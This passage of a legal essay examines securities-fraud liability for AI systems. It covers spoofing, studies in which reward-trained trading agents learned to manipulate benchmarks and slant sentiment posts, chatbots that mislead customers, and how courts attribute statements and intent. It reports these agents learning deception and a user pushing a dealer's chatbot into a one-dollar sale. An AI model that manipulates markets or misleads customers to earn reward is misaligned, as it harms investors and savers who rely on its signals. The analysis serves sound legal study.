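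In The Indiana Lawyer's *7th Circuit affirms conviction for spoofing spree*, Craig Pirrong, a finance professor, warns that honest traders may trade less if they fear that a canceled order could bring a criminal charge. The evidence against Coscia was strong enough that his case does little to justify that fear. A case without testimony like Park's or such lopsided records would better test whether the fear is justified.

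Intent may well be harder to show for an AI trading agent than it was for Coscia. He told a programmer what he wanted, and the programmer wrote it down as rules, so the program's design showed his intent. A company that trained an agent only to make money might have had no such conversation and written no such rules.

### When purpose is the only difference

Some manipulators never cancel anything. They buy and sell for real, with real money, and only the reason for the trades is suspect.

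Fox and colleagues give the example of an investor who holds a $250,000 bond that converts into shares at the share price on the day of conversion. At $10 a share, the bond would convert into 25,000 shares. The investor first borrows and sells 50,000 shares, which pushes the price down from $10 to $5 and brings in $375,000, an average of $7.50 a share. The bond now converts into 50,000 shares, exactly enough to return the borrowed ones. The investor has turned $250,000 into $375,000, and every sale was genuine.

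American courts disagree on whether trading like this is illegal under Section 10(b). In *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* (2001), which involved a similar arrangement, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia said that manipulation requires someone to inject "inaccurate information" into the market, and that lawful sales do not. That same year, the federal appeals court in Washington held that trades can be manipulative "solely because of the actor's purpose". The Supreme Court declined to settle the disagreement in 2016.

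*SEC v. Lek Securities* shows the second view in practice. The SEC accused the trading firm Avalon of two schemes. One was layering, a form of spoofing that uses several orders at different prices. In the other, Avalon bought and sold stocks at a loss to move the prices of options on those stocks, and made a larger profit on the options. The defendants argued that open-market trades could not be manipulation. A federal judge in New York rejected that argument in 2017, and in 2019 a jury found Avalon liable.

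If purpose alone can make a trade illegal, the outcome of a case can depend on how the court determines that purpose. Gina-Gail Fletcher, a law professor at Duke, has criticized the heavy reliance on intent in such cases and would give more weight to the harm trading does to the market. In *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021), Fletcher adds that liability requires a state of mind that an algorithm cannot legally form, so the threat of punishment deters less as algorithms do more of the trading.

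Fox and colleagues, two lawyers and an economist, agree that intent tests have produced confusion, but they keep the idea of an improper purpose. They define it as trading to profit solely from one's own effect on the price. A person who happens to make money that way without knowing it is not a manipulator, even if the trades look identical. They would have courts infer the purpose from circumstances that anyone can observe, and they look for two in particular:

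- **An outside interest in the price.** An executive whose bonus depends on the share price at a particular moment buys shares just before it. Hardly anyone would trade at exactly that moment for another reason, so the timing and the bonus together are enough.
- **Small losing trades that test the market.** A trader can profit without an outside interest if buying pushes the price up more than selling pushes it down. That is rare and hard to foresee, so a trader who relies on it may first place small orders to see how easily the price moves. Fox and colleagues cite research on eight high-frequency traders who regularly lost money on small orders and at times made a lot on large ones.

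The first of these suits AI rather well, because a court can examine the agent's contracts and the times of its trades without asking what anyone was thinking. Avalon's options would also satisfy this test. The second is harder to apply, because Fox and colleagues would still require proof that the trader had good reason to expect the lopsided price movement.

Their example of an innocent trader who profits by accident is also less reassuring when the trader is a machine that learns. The first such profit may be luck, but training then makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever earned the money. After a thousand repetitions, luck is no longer a believable explanation, even though nobody has formed a purpose in the ordinary sense. Fletcher's objection seems strongest in this case.

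### Trading agents that learned to manipulate

Researchers have studied such manipulation with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually favors the actions that score well. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models spoofing and pinging together because they differ in legal status but rest on the same idea. If the score measures only profit, it does not steer the program toward the lawful practice.

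In Rauterberg and colleagues' benchmark experiment, the agent's outside interest was its contract tied to the benchmark. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) add in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* that the combined gains from trading in the market fell, so the manipulation destroyed value there as well as transferring it. The other traders followed "zero-intelligence" strategies, simple rules with a random element, and could not learn what the agent was doing. Real traders might notice and trade against the agent, so the experiment may overstate its profit.

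*Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) simulated a market in which some traders ignored the order book and others used it to predict prices. A simple spoofing strategy misled the second group, distorted prices and reduced the total gains from trade. Ignoring the book would protect traders from spoofing, but it would also make prices less accurate. The researchers wrote the spoofing strategy, so the study explains why spoofing succeeds but is not evidence that a machine would discover it.

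Wang and Wellman (2020), in *Market Manipulation*, trained one program to disguise manipulative orders as those of a normal trader while keeping their effect, and another to tell the two apart. The disguised orders came to look like an ordinary dealer's. The purpose was to help regulators build better detectors, but a manipulator could use similar methods to remove most signs of unusual trading. That would make prosecution harder, since much of the case against Coscia rested on how unusual his trading looked.

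*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes the experiment closest to a chatbot, a simulation that combined a trading agent with a language model. Byrd notes that in an earlier study of his, an agent had discovered by accident that spoofing was the most profitable strategy. In the 2025 simulation, the agent chose about every 30 seconds how many shares to buy or sell and how positive a sentiment score to give the stock, from −1 to 1. A language model turned that score into a social media post. A second trader, the sentiment agent, read a sample of recent posts about once a minute and bought or sold according to their sentiment.

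Byrd replayed five days of real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one fund. He scored the learning agent only on the change in the value of its holdings and gave it no information about what its actions meant. He ran 180 trials in which it could trade but not post, and another 180 in which it could do both. When it could post, its average profit was 50% higher, at about $803 a day compared with $533, and it did better on seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that it had learned to slant its posts so that the sentiment agent traded in its favor.

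The result is suggestive, but there are reasons for caution:

- Results varied enormously from trial to trial. For Tesla, the standard deviation was more than $2,700 with posting, compared with an average improvement of $270 across all nine securities.
- The sentiment agent's average loss grew by only about $2.50 a day. Most of the extra profit probably came from the replayed orders, which could not react as real traders would.
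- The sentiment agent followed a fixed rule and could not learn to distrust the feed.
- Byrd measured these profits on the same trading periods he had used to train the agent.

Some of the posts contained plain falsehoods, such as a claim that 10,000 shares had been sold in minutes. But the learning agent chose only the tone, and the language model supplied the words. A company could presumably stop the model from inventing facts and still have an agent that had learned when to use an excited tone.

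### European rules that look to effect

The European Union avoids some of these difficulties by defining manipulation largely by its effect on the market. Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation covers any order, trade or other behavior that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price, as well as trading that holds a price at an artificial level. A regulator does not have to prove intent. The trader can avoid liability only by showing that the trade had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that regulators have formally accepted. Article 12 separately covers any behavior that manipulates the calculation of a benchmark, which closely describes what the agent in the benchmark experiment did.

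A person who spreads false or misleading information through the media or the internet commits manipulation only if they knew, or ought to have known, that it was false or misleading. An agent like Byrd's would therefore fall under two standards. Its trades would be judged mainly by their effect, and its posts by what someone knew or ought to have known.

An effect test can catch honest trades. A pension fund that sells a large block of shares to pay its members may well mislead other traders, who wonder what it knows about the company. The defense of legitimate reasons is meant for such cases, but regulators have formally accepted very few market practices, so honest traders depend partly on regulators' judgment. A broad definition also does not guarantee deterrence. *AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime* argues that liability under the regulation can still fail to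 deter manipulation by AI, partly because autonomous trading systems are opaque.

The EU's AI Act applies the same idea outside markets. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior. The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

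The word "purposefully" is hard to reconcile with "effect". A company whose chatbot learned to pressure customers could argue that nobody had chosen the technique on purpose. The Act's preamble weakens that argument by explaining that the company need not have intended to cause significant harm, but the company could still point out that intending harm is different from choosing a technique. The requirement of significant harm is another obstacle. A loss of $2,000, like those in the fund example, might be significant for a cautious saver, but a court could reasonably find that it was not.

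### False signals from a chatbot

A wash sale or a spoof order works because people take it as evidence, when the manipulator has made it worthless as evidence. Chatbots and other AI systems can send the same kind of signal. People take a review as evidence that a customer tried the product, and a hundred similar comments as evidence that a hundred people reached the same opinion separately. One program posting under a hundred names therefore resembles a trader selling shares to himself. The order of a list can also be a misleading signal, as when an assistant puts a product first because the seller paid for the place and the user assumes it was the best match.

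Existing law already covers the crudest forms of invented consensus. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has forbidden businesses to create or sell reviews by customers who do not exist. Invented consensus is often a false statement about how many people do something. If the fund company's chatbot told a nervous customer that most people who ask about insurance go on to buy the fund, anyone with the company's records could check whether that was true.

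Selective truth is more difficult. Suppose the chatbot had correctly told all 50,000 customers that the bond fund was not insured, but the company had rewarded it for sales. It might learn to follow that answer with comforting facts, such as the quality of the bonds and the fund's good recent years, and leave out how far the price could fall. A customer who hears only about the good years could fairly argue that this is a half-truth under Rule 10b-5(b). That argument weakens as the chatbot relies less on facts and more on flattery, urgency or asking again at a better moment.

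One way to separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion is to ask whether the technique would still work if its target knew about it. Nobody would lower a price because of an order they knew to be a spoof, and a reader who knew one program had written all the reviews of a product would ignore them. A discount, by contrast, still works when the customer knows the shop wants a sale. The test fits *Santa Fe*, where full disclosure defeated the claim.

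The securities-law model also leaves gaps, because flattery and pressure often work on people who see exactly what is happening. American securities law would seldom treat such tactics as manipulation, though Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act might if they impaired the person's judgment badly enough. Under the Act's preamble, ordinary lawful advertising is not manipulative in itself.

The presumption that Fox and colleagues draw from an outside interest does not transfer very well to sales. In a stock market, a hidden stake in the price explains trades that otherwise make no sense. A seller's stake in a sale is normal, and customers expect it from a fund company's own chatbot. They may not expect a general-purpose assistant to earn a commission when it recommends the same fund. That commission is much closer to Avalon's options, because it explains the advice and the user cannot see it.

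## Deciding whose statement it is: the user or the deployer

A court must attribute a falsehood to someone before it can hold anyone liable for it. Attribution is easy for a signed press release but harder for a chatbot's answer, because the user typed the question, the deployer put the bot on its website, and neither chose the words.

### The maker of a statement

The main securities rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Janus Capital Group, Inc. v. First Derivative Traders* (2011). Janus Capital Group had created a family of mutual funds, which one of its subsidiaries managed. The funds' prospectuses suggested that the managers would discourage market timing, a strategy that exploits delays in how funds calculate their prices and harms a fund's other investors. In September 2003, New York's attorney general alleged that the group had secretly allowed market timing. Investors withdrew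 money from the funds, and the group's shares fell from $17.68 to $13.50 in less than four weeks. Its shareholders sued the group and the subsidiary, which they said had helped to write the prospectuses.

They lost by five votes to four. Clause (b) of Rule 10b-5 forbids a person to "make" an untrue statement, and the majority held that the maker is whoever has "ultimate authority" over the statement, meaning the power to decide its content and whether and how to communicate it. Here the maker was the funds' own legal entity, which filed the prospectuses and had a separate board of trustees. The majority compared the subsidiary to a speechwriter, who may draft every word of a speech that somebody else controls and takes the blame for. It added that the appearance of a statement under one party's name is ordinarily strong evidence that this party alone made it.

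The majority was protecting a 1994 decision that stopped private investors from using Rule 10b-5 against people who merely help a fraud, although the SEC can still pursue them. If "make" had been read broadly, most of those helpers would have counted as makers, and private investors could have sued them.

*Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) closed part of the gap this left. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker at a small brokerage, emailed two prospective investors that a client company had $10 million in "confirmed assets", though he knew the company had written most of them off and reported less than $400,000. His boss had supplied and approved the text, so the boss was the maker of the statement. The Supreme Court still held Lorenzo liable under clauses (a) and (c), which cover schemes and conduct, because he had knowingly sent investors a falsehood with intent to defraud.

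A user who has a model write a false post and then publishes it is clearly the post's maker under *Janus*, because the user decided whether to publish it. The model's role was like a speechwriter's. If an employee then forwards the post to clients knowing it is false, *Lorenzo* covers the employee as well.

Suppose an investor asks an assistant about a company, receives an invented figure for its losses, and posts the figure as his own research. He is still the maker of the statement, since under *Janus* the maker is whoever has authority over a statement, even if someone else composed it. But he lacks scienter unless he was reckless, and *Lorenzo* does not help the plaintiff because the defendant in that case knew the truth. If the investor had instead posted a screenshot with the words "this is what the chatbot told me", it would be doubtful that he made the statement about the losses,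 because his own statement was only that the chatbot had told him so, which was true.

The test is harder to apply when a deployer's bot answers unsupervised, because nobody exercises authority over the particular words. The deployer probably still counts as having made the statement. The test is who has authority, and a company does not give up authority over its own website by choosing not to read it. The company decides whether the bot runs, which documents it draws on and which subjects are off limits. The customer also sees the company's name above the answer.

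A deployer's defense lawyer could cite a footnote in which the U.S. Supreme Court said that merely hosting a document on a website does not make it the host's own statement. The Court was thinking of other people's documents, such as the company prospectuses on the SEC's website. A chatbot's answer has no owner besides the deployer, except possibly the user.

A customer who asks a chatbot an honest question controls only the subject of the answer, but sometimes a user controls so much of the content that the statement is nearly the user's own. In December 2023, a user told a California Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree with anything a customer said, then got it to accept an offer of one dollar for a new SUV. That user had more control over the content than the dealer did and could hardly claim to have been deceived by it.

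### Employers and controlling persons

Two older rules make one party liable for another's wrongs. Under employer liability, a company is responsible for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the company itself was not at fault. Most federal appeals courts apply this rule to securities fraud. Section 20(a) of the 1934 Act also makes anyone who controls a violator liable, unless the controller acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. The controller may be a parent company or a dominant executive.

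Both rules are derivative, meaning that they hold one person liable for another's wrong. Section 20(a) applies to a person who controls "any person liable", so a plaintiff must first show that someone else broke the law. Employer liability likewise requires a wrong by an employee. A chatbot is not a person in law and cannot commit securities fraud, so neither rule makes a company liable for its chatbot's statements alone, even though companies control their software much more tightly than their staff.

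Justice Breyer's dissent in *Janus* described a similar gap. He imagined managers who write a false prospectus and fool their own board of trustees into issuing it. The managers are not liable as makers, because the board made the statement, and Section 20(a) does not apply to them, because the board they influence has violated nothing. The majority left open whether Section 20(b), which forbids a person to do through another what would be unlawful to do directly, covers such managers. That section also refers to acting through another "person", so it may be no better suited to software.

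The gap matters less than it first appears when a company uses its own bot. If the company is the maker of the statement, a plaintiff needs no second wrongdoer, and Section 20(a) can still apply to a parent that controls the company. The company can also be liable as an employer if a human employee did something wrong, such as reading a complaint about the bot and ignoring it. But neither rule supplies a guilty mind for an answer that no employee knew about.

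### Agency law when the agent is software

Agency law governs relationships in which one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies it to AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction does not specify which methods the agent may use, when it should seek approval or whether it may delegate to other agents. Lawyers have long dealt with the same questions about human agents, under headings such as authority, loyalty and unequal information.

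Agency law fits AI imperfectly. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the leading American summary of the subject, defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree to it, and software can't agree to anything. Kolt therefore treats agency law as a source of principles and argues that AI agents need new legal and technical infrastructure. He doubts that the usual ways of keeping agents honest, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on systems that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret.

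An official comment in the 2006 Restatement (Third) of Agency classifies computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, and treats an unforeseen malfunction like that of any other instrument. A principal is generally liable when a human agent misleads a customer while appearing to act with authority, even if the principal knew nothing about it. It would be strange if a company could avoid that liability by replacing the employee with a machine.

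Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's CodeX center, reach a similar result in a 2026 white paper. They call AI systems "phantom agents" because the systems affect people's legal rights without being legal persons. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the argument for litigators. Gervais and Nay separate status, or whether an AI system is a person, from attribution, or whose conduct its actions count as. They accept that an AI system is not a person. Courts already decide questions of attribution for companies, which have no minds either. A court can attribute an AI system's conduct to a developer, deployer or user without deciding whether the system is conscious.

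Gervais and Nay go on to propose five factors for deciding when a court should treat such conduct as intentional:

- how far the system went beyond what a human told it to do;
- whether it pursued a goal persistently in the face of obstacles;
- whether its makers designed it to win trust or emotional attachment;
- how hard its behavior is to explain or reconstruct;
- where it operates, including whether its users are vulnerable.

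The fund company's chatbot would score low on persistence because it answered a question and stopped. It would score higher on the last factor if many of its users were cautious savers. The factors are unweighted, so two judges could easily reach opposite results. Lee and colleagues point out that the factors are not yet a legal test. The attribution argument is more convincing and does not depend on the factors.

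California has put part of that argument into a statute, AB 316, signed in October 2025. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from defending a civil suit on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still raise other defenses and dispute causation, foreseeability and others' share of the blame, and the plaintiff must still prove whatever fault the claim requires.

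### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In a Canadian dispute over a fairly small sum, Air Canada tried to avoid liability by arguing that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already traveled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's reply linked to the page that stated the policy correctly.

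Moffatt bought tickets for about C$1,640 and applied for the partial refund in time, but the airline refused it. A representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and offered a C$200 coupon. Moffatt turned it down and took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small claims.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. The argument would probably have failed even if the chatbot had been a human employee, because employers are liable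 for what their staff carelessly tell customers.

Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. The link to the correct policy did not excuse the airline, since Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. In February 2024, Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the price Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

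The decision is more famous than its authority warrants. It binds no other court, and Air Canada gave the tribunal little evidence, not even an account of how the chatbot worked. Lee and colleagues seem about right to describe it as a straightforward consumer dispute that shows how hard it is for an organization to distance itself from its own chatbot. The case settles less about fault, because a company that could show careful testing might have met the standard that Air Canada failed.

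### The Munich injunction against Google

A German court has considered the question in much more depth, in a case about Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries that a language model writes and Google displays with the ordinary search results. On January 20, 2026, someone searched for the name of Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, together with *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and stated that the business was known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscription traps, kept demanding money from people who had already paid and often changed its name to avoid being traced. A search six days later produced a second overview, which described unexpected invoices for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many recipients could not remember.

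The model had apparently mixed up the publisher with other firms. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning that concerned a different business and did not mention the publisher. The publisher and its subsidiary sent Google a lawyer's letter on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. On February 10, a search still returned much the same text.

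In a judgment dated May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop repeating most of the claims (LG München I, 2026). For each repetition, Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 or, for its managers, up to six months' detention. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) dates the ruling to Friday, June 12, which seems to be the day the news agencies' reports appeared.

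German law allows an injunction against anyone who directly causes an unlawful interference with another's rights, whether or not they were at fault. Search engines normally avoid this rule because the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, treats them as indirect participants, who need to act only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. The court reasons that nobody could use the internet without search engines, and that their operators cannot check pages written by strangers.

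LG München I declined to extend this protection to AI Overviews, for several reasons:

- The overviews used their own words and their own structure, from the opening "Yes" to a closing section of advice on what customers should do.
- Some claims appeared in none of the linked pages, including the supposed connection with the other firms. The court gave this point the most weight.
- Google introduced the system, and only Google can influence its algorithms.
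- People can find their way around the internet without the overviews, because ordinary search results already do that job.
- Google can check an overview against the pages it draws on without contacting the authors of those pages.

The court was also concerned that if Google had to remove only obvious violations, a company harmed by a less obvious falsehood would have nobody to sue. The publishers could not sue the websites the overview drew on, because those websites had never made the false claims. This argument is quite persuasive for invented claims, but weaker when an overview accurately repeats someone else's lie, because the victim can then sue the liar.

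Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could discover the truth by further research. German courts already apply this rule when people read only the headlines on a newspaper's front page. The judges also found that the overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* highlights the court's further remark that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everyone had to check every link. A more prominent warning would address the lack of hints but not this objection about usefulness.

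The court classified the claim that the publisher was known for dubious practices as an opinion. German constitutional law strongly protects opinions, but the court gave this one less protection than usual, partly because it rested on false facts and partly because an algorithm had produced it and it expressed nobody's conviction. The basis for an opinion also matters under *Omnicare*.

The court refused to ban two of the statements the publishers challenged. The first was that they worked with a debt collection agency. The court found this claim not damaging enough to put the burden of proof on Google, and the publishers had not shown it to be false. The second was that they sold subscriptions in a dubious way and collected debts, which the court said neither overview contained. That is a little odd, because the last sentence of the first overview, which the judgment reproduces, attributes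 almost exactly this conduct to "a well-known scheme" and also warns readers about the publisher.

Connor reports that Google announced an appeal, but no appeal court appears to have ruled by early December 2026, so the injunction is still a preliminary ruling by a court of first instance. The court awarded no damages, which generally do require fault under German law.

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court reached a different result on different facts. Google's AI texts had named a perfume maker's brands alongside cheaper "scent twins", with links to the sellers. According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the court held that this was not trademark use by Google, because users would see the texts as a search format and each statement matched a linked result. SKW Schwarz considers the two rulings compatible. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) prefers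 the Berlin approach and argues that writing a result in full sentences should not by itself make it the operator's statement, because search engines have always processed information automatically. It also raises the concern that operators will suppress too much.

That objection has some force against the Munich court's point about wording and structure, but little against the invented connection, which no page had asserted. The court also held that Google had adopted complaints that may have come from customer reviews, because it had reformulated them as its own statements. An appeal court could easily reject that holding and still uphold the injunction over the invented claims.

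### The fund company and the outsider

On these authorities, all 2,000 wrong answers about deposit insurance are probably the fund company's own statements. The company differs from the mutual fund manager protected in *Janus* because the false statements here appeared in the company's own chat window, while those in *Janus* appeared in the funds' prospectuses. If the bond fund is a separate legal entity, as American mutual funds usually are, it probably did not make the statements. Holding it liable would also be undesirable, because its only assets belong to its investors, including the 500 who were misled.

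The customers could not use the German right that the publishers relied on, because it protects the subject of a falsehood, not the people it deceives. But the Munich court's reasoning about whose statement the answer was applies more strongly to the fund company than to Google. The fund company only had to compare an answer with its own documents, whereas Google had to compare an overview with pages written by strangers. The first complaint also gave the company strong reason to check. That complaint is relevant to the company's fault for the later purchases, but it does not change whose statement the earlier answers were, so attribution covers the full $1,000,000.

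In a different case, the chatbot works perfectly, but an outsider uses the same model through another service to write 1,000 posts under invented names, all claiming that the fund has frozen withdrawals. The fund company is now the target of the falsehood, and it is irrelevant that the company licenses the same model.

| What happens | Whose statement it probably is | Position under Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
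| The outsider publishes the 1,000 posts | The outsider's; the invented names belong to nobody who could share the blame | Maker with scienter |
| An AI agent writes and publishes them after the outsider sets the goal | Still the outsider's, who chose to publish and could stop the agent | Maker with scienter |
| A worried saver believes a post and repeats it as fact | The saver's | Maker, but without scienter unless reckless |
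| A broker who knows the truth forwards a post to clients | The outsider's | Liable for spreading it, as in *Lorenzo* |
| A search engine's AI summary tells savers that the fund has frozen withdrawals | The search operator's, on the Munich court's reasoning | Probably the maker, but without scienter if it knew nothing |

The company that supplied the model to the outsider looks like the speechwriter in *Janus*, although other areas of law may still reach it.

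The AI summary raises the problem Justice Breyer described in his dissent. The search operator made the summary without knowing that the claim was false, while the outsider, who knew, did not make it. The outsider remains liable for the posts, and planting them so that a search engine would repeat them could be a scheme under clauses (a) and (c). A saver who read only the summary would need the scheme theory to recover from the outsider. Under the Munich approach, the fund company could obtain an injunction against the search operator without proving fault, but the saver could not recover from the operator under Rule 10b-5 unless the operator had been at least reckless.

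## Proving state of mind when no person intended the deception

Even if all 2,000 wrong answers count as the fund company's own statements, customers who sue under Rule 10b-5 must also prove scienter. In most fraud cases, the defendant knew what it had said, and the parties argue about whether it knew the statement was false. Here, the fund company knew that the bond fund had no deposit insurance, but at first nobody there knew that the chatbot was telling customers it did.

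### Intent, recklessness and negligence

Investors cannot win a Rule 10b-5 suit by proving carelessness alone. The U.S. Supreme Court established this in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976). For about twenty years, Ernst & Ernst audited a small Chicago brokerage whose president, Leston Nay, persuaded customers to invest in high-yield escrow accounts that did not exist. Nay let nobody else open his mail, even when he was away. The customers argued that a proper audit would have uncovered this practice, and then the fraud. They accused the auditors of "inexcusable negligence" and said expressly that they were not alleging deliberate fraud.

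In *Hochfelder*, the Court held that negligence was not enough for liability under Section 10(b). It read the section's wording, especially "manipulative", "device" and "contrivance", as referring to knowing or intentional misconduct. It also noted that where Congress wanted investors to recover for carelessness, as in Section 11 of the 1933 Act, it said so and attached procedural limits. A company that never tested its chatbot is in much the same position as the auditors in that case. A proper check would have found the problem, but failing to check is not fraud under *Hochfelder*.

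In a footnote, the Court left open whether recklessness is enough, and it has never settled the question. The appeals courts that have ruled on it all accept recklessness in some form. Many use the definition from *Sundstrand v. Sun Chemical*, a 1977 Seventh Circuit decision, which requires an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading investors. The defendant must have known about the danger, or it must have been "so obvious that the actor must have been aware of it". The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and therefore many AI companies, requires "deliberate recklessness", which is closer to intent.

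The SEC can sue for negligence under parts of Section 17(a) because of the wording of the section's three clauses, which the Supreme Court examined separately in *Aaron v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (1980). The first forbids a scheme "to defraud", which implies intent. The second forbids obtaining money by means of an untrue statement, and the third forbids conduct that "operates or would operate as a fraud" on the buyer. The Court found that neither the second nor the third mentions the defendant's state of mind. Rule 10b-5 contains very similar wording, but negligence is not enough to violate it, because Section 10(b) requires scienter and an SEC rule cannot reach further than the statute behind it.

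The Supreme Court has not decided whether investors can sue under Section 17(a), and most appeals courts now say that they cannot.

### The "strong inference"

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires a private plaintiff's complaint to state facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter, and it generally delays the exchange of evidence until the judge has ruled on a motion to dismiss. In *Tellabs v. Makor Issues & Rights* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the judge must assume the alleged facts are true, consider them together, and compare the guilty explanation with the innocent ones. The plaintiff meets the test if the guilty explanation is "cogent and at least as compelling" as any innocent one.

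Many securities fraud suits fail on scienter, the required state of mind. Mealey's (2026) reports that on July 27, 2026, the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit against Teladoc, an online health care company, over statements it made after an $18.5 billion merger, because the investors had not adequately alleged scienter. A Law360 article for defense lawyers says that no element of a securities fraud claim is more "plaintiff-hostile", but warns that a company's arguments are weakest when they contradict its own governance and disclosure work.

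The requirement is particularly hard for people misled by a chatbot to meet. Each customer may have a transcript proving what the chatbot said, but the company holds all the complaint logs, test results and internal messages that would show what it knew. For the period before the first complaint, the innocent explanation, that nobody had noticed, is also much more likely than a guilty one.

### A company's state of mind

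Courts disagree about whose knowledge counts as the company's. The Fifth Circuit looks at the officials who made or approved the statement or supplied information for it, and refuses to add together what different employees knew. The Sixth Circuit, in a 2014 suit against Omnicare, also counted the knowledge of senior managers who tolerated a false statement after the company had made it. The Second and Seventh Circuits allow a complaint to support an inference that the company had the required state of mind even if it doesn't identify the guilty employee.

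Judge Richard Posner explained the last approach when *Tellabs* returned to the Seventh Circuit. Suppose General Motors announced that it had sold one million SUVs in 2006, and the real number was zero. An investor could not say which executive had lied, but somebody senior enough to approve such an announcement must have known it was false.

The example depends on senior people approving announcements, but nobody approves a chatbot's individual answers. A court might still draw the inference if the errors were dramatic enough. If the chatbot had told all 50,000 customers that the fund was insured, it would be hard to believe that nobody in charge had noticed, but a company could easily miss an error rate of 4%.

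A more realistic problem is that the relevant knowledge may be divided among employees. Suppose one employee read the customer's complaint and another had read the developer's warning about questions of this kind. Together they would have recognized a recurring fault, but each could have thought the matter minor. Most courts will not combine what two innocent employees knew to establish a guilty state of mind. The Sixth Circuit's rule suits AI better than the others because leaving a faulty system running amounts to tolerating its statements, but the complaint would have to reach a senior manager. It would probably not be enough that a junior employee read it and closed the file.

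Some courts also infer that executives know the basic facts of their company's main business. JD Supra's *February Securities Litigation Brief* describes how the Ninth Circuit accepted this "core operations" theory in a suit against Funko, a collectible figurine maker accused of hiding a growing pile of unsold inventory. In the fund example, the theory would mainly prove that executives knew the fund was uninsured, which nobody disputes. To prove that they knew what the chatbot was saying, customers would have to argue that the chatbot was a core operation. That argument might succeed against a company that sells mostly through its chatbot.

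### Evidence of a human's scienter

Coscia's instructions to his programmer gave prosecutors unusually direct evidence of intent. Without such instructions, lawyers have to rely on evidence of how people built, tested and supervised the system.

| Evidence | What it may prove | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Someone asked for deception, or for a method that works only by deceiving | "Increase sales" names no method, and the company may also have told the system to obey the law |
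| Reward design | The company rewarded sales and attached no cost to false answers, so it accepted an obvious danger | Nearly every business rewards sales, and the designers may not have foreseen what the system would learn |
| Test results | The company knew the error rate before launch | A company that ran no tests has no results, and an overall error rate may hide errors on one subject |
| Ignored warnings | A developer, employee or customer had described the fault | The warning was too general, or nobody with authority read it |
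| A decision to leave the system running | The company knew of the fault and accepted further harm | It needed time to investigate, or nobody made a decision at all |

Instructions are easier to obtain now that people type them to machines that keep records. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that attorney-client privilege did not protect documents that a fraud defendant had created with a chatbot. The ruling did not decide whether any use of AI was manipulation.

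Requiring proof of knowledge can discourage companies from testing their chatbots. A company that finds a 4% error rate has created evidence against itself, when without the test it could truthfully have said that it did not know. The doctrine of willful blindness helps only a little, because it generally requires the defendant to have believed that a fact was probably true and to have deliberately avoided confirming it. Recklessness covers more cases, since a danger can be so obvious that a claim of ignorance is not believable. By late 2026, everyone who deploys a chatbot knows that chatbots make mistakes, but this probably does not make it obvious that a particular chatbot is giving wrong answers about deposit insurance, and if it did, every company with a chatbot would be reckless.

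A company's decision to keep a system running after learning what it is doing is usually the best evidence of the company's state of mind. By then, the company knows the truth and knows that the system's statements are false, as the defendant does in an ordinary fraud case.

### When no human knew

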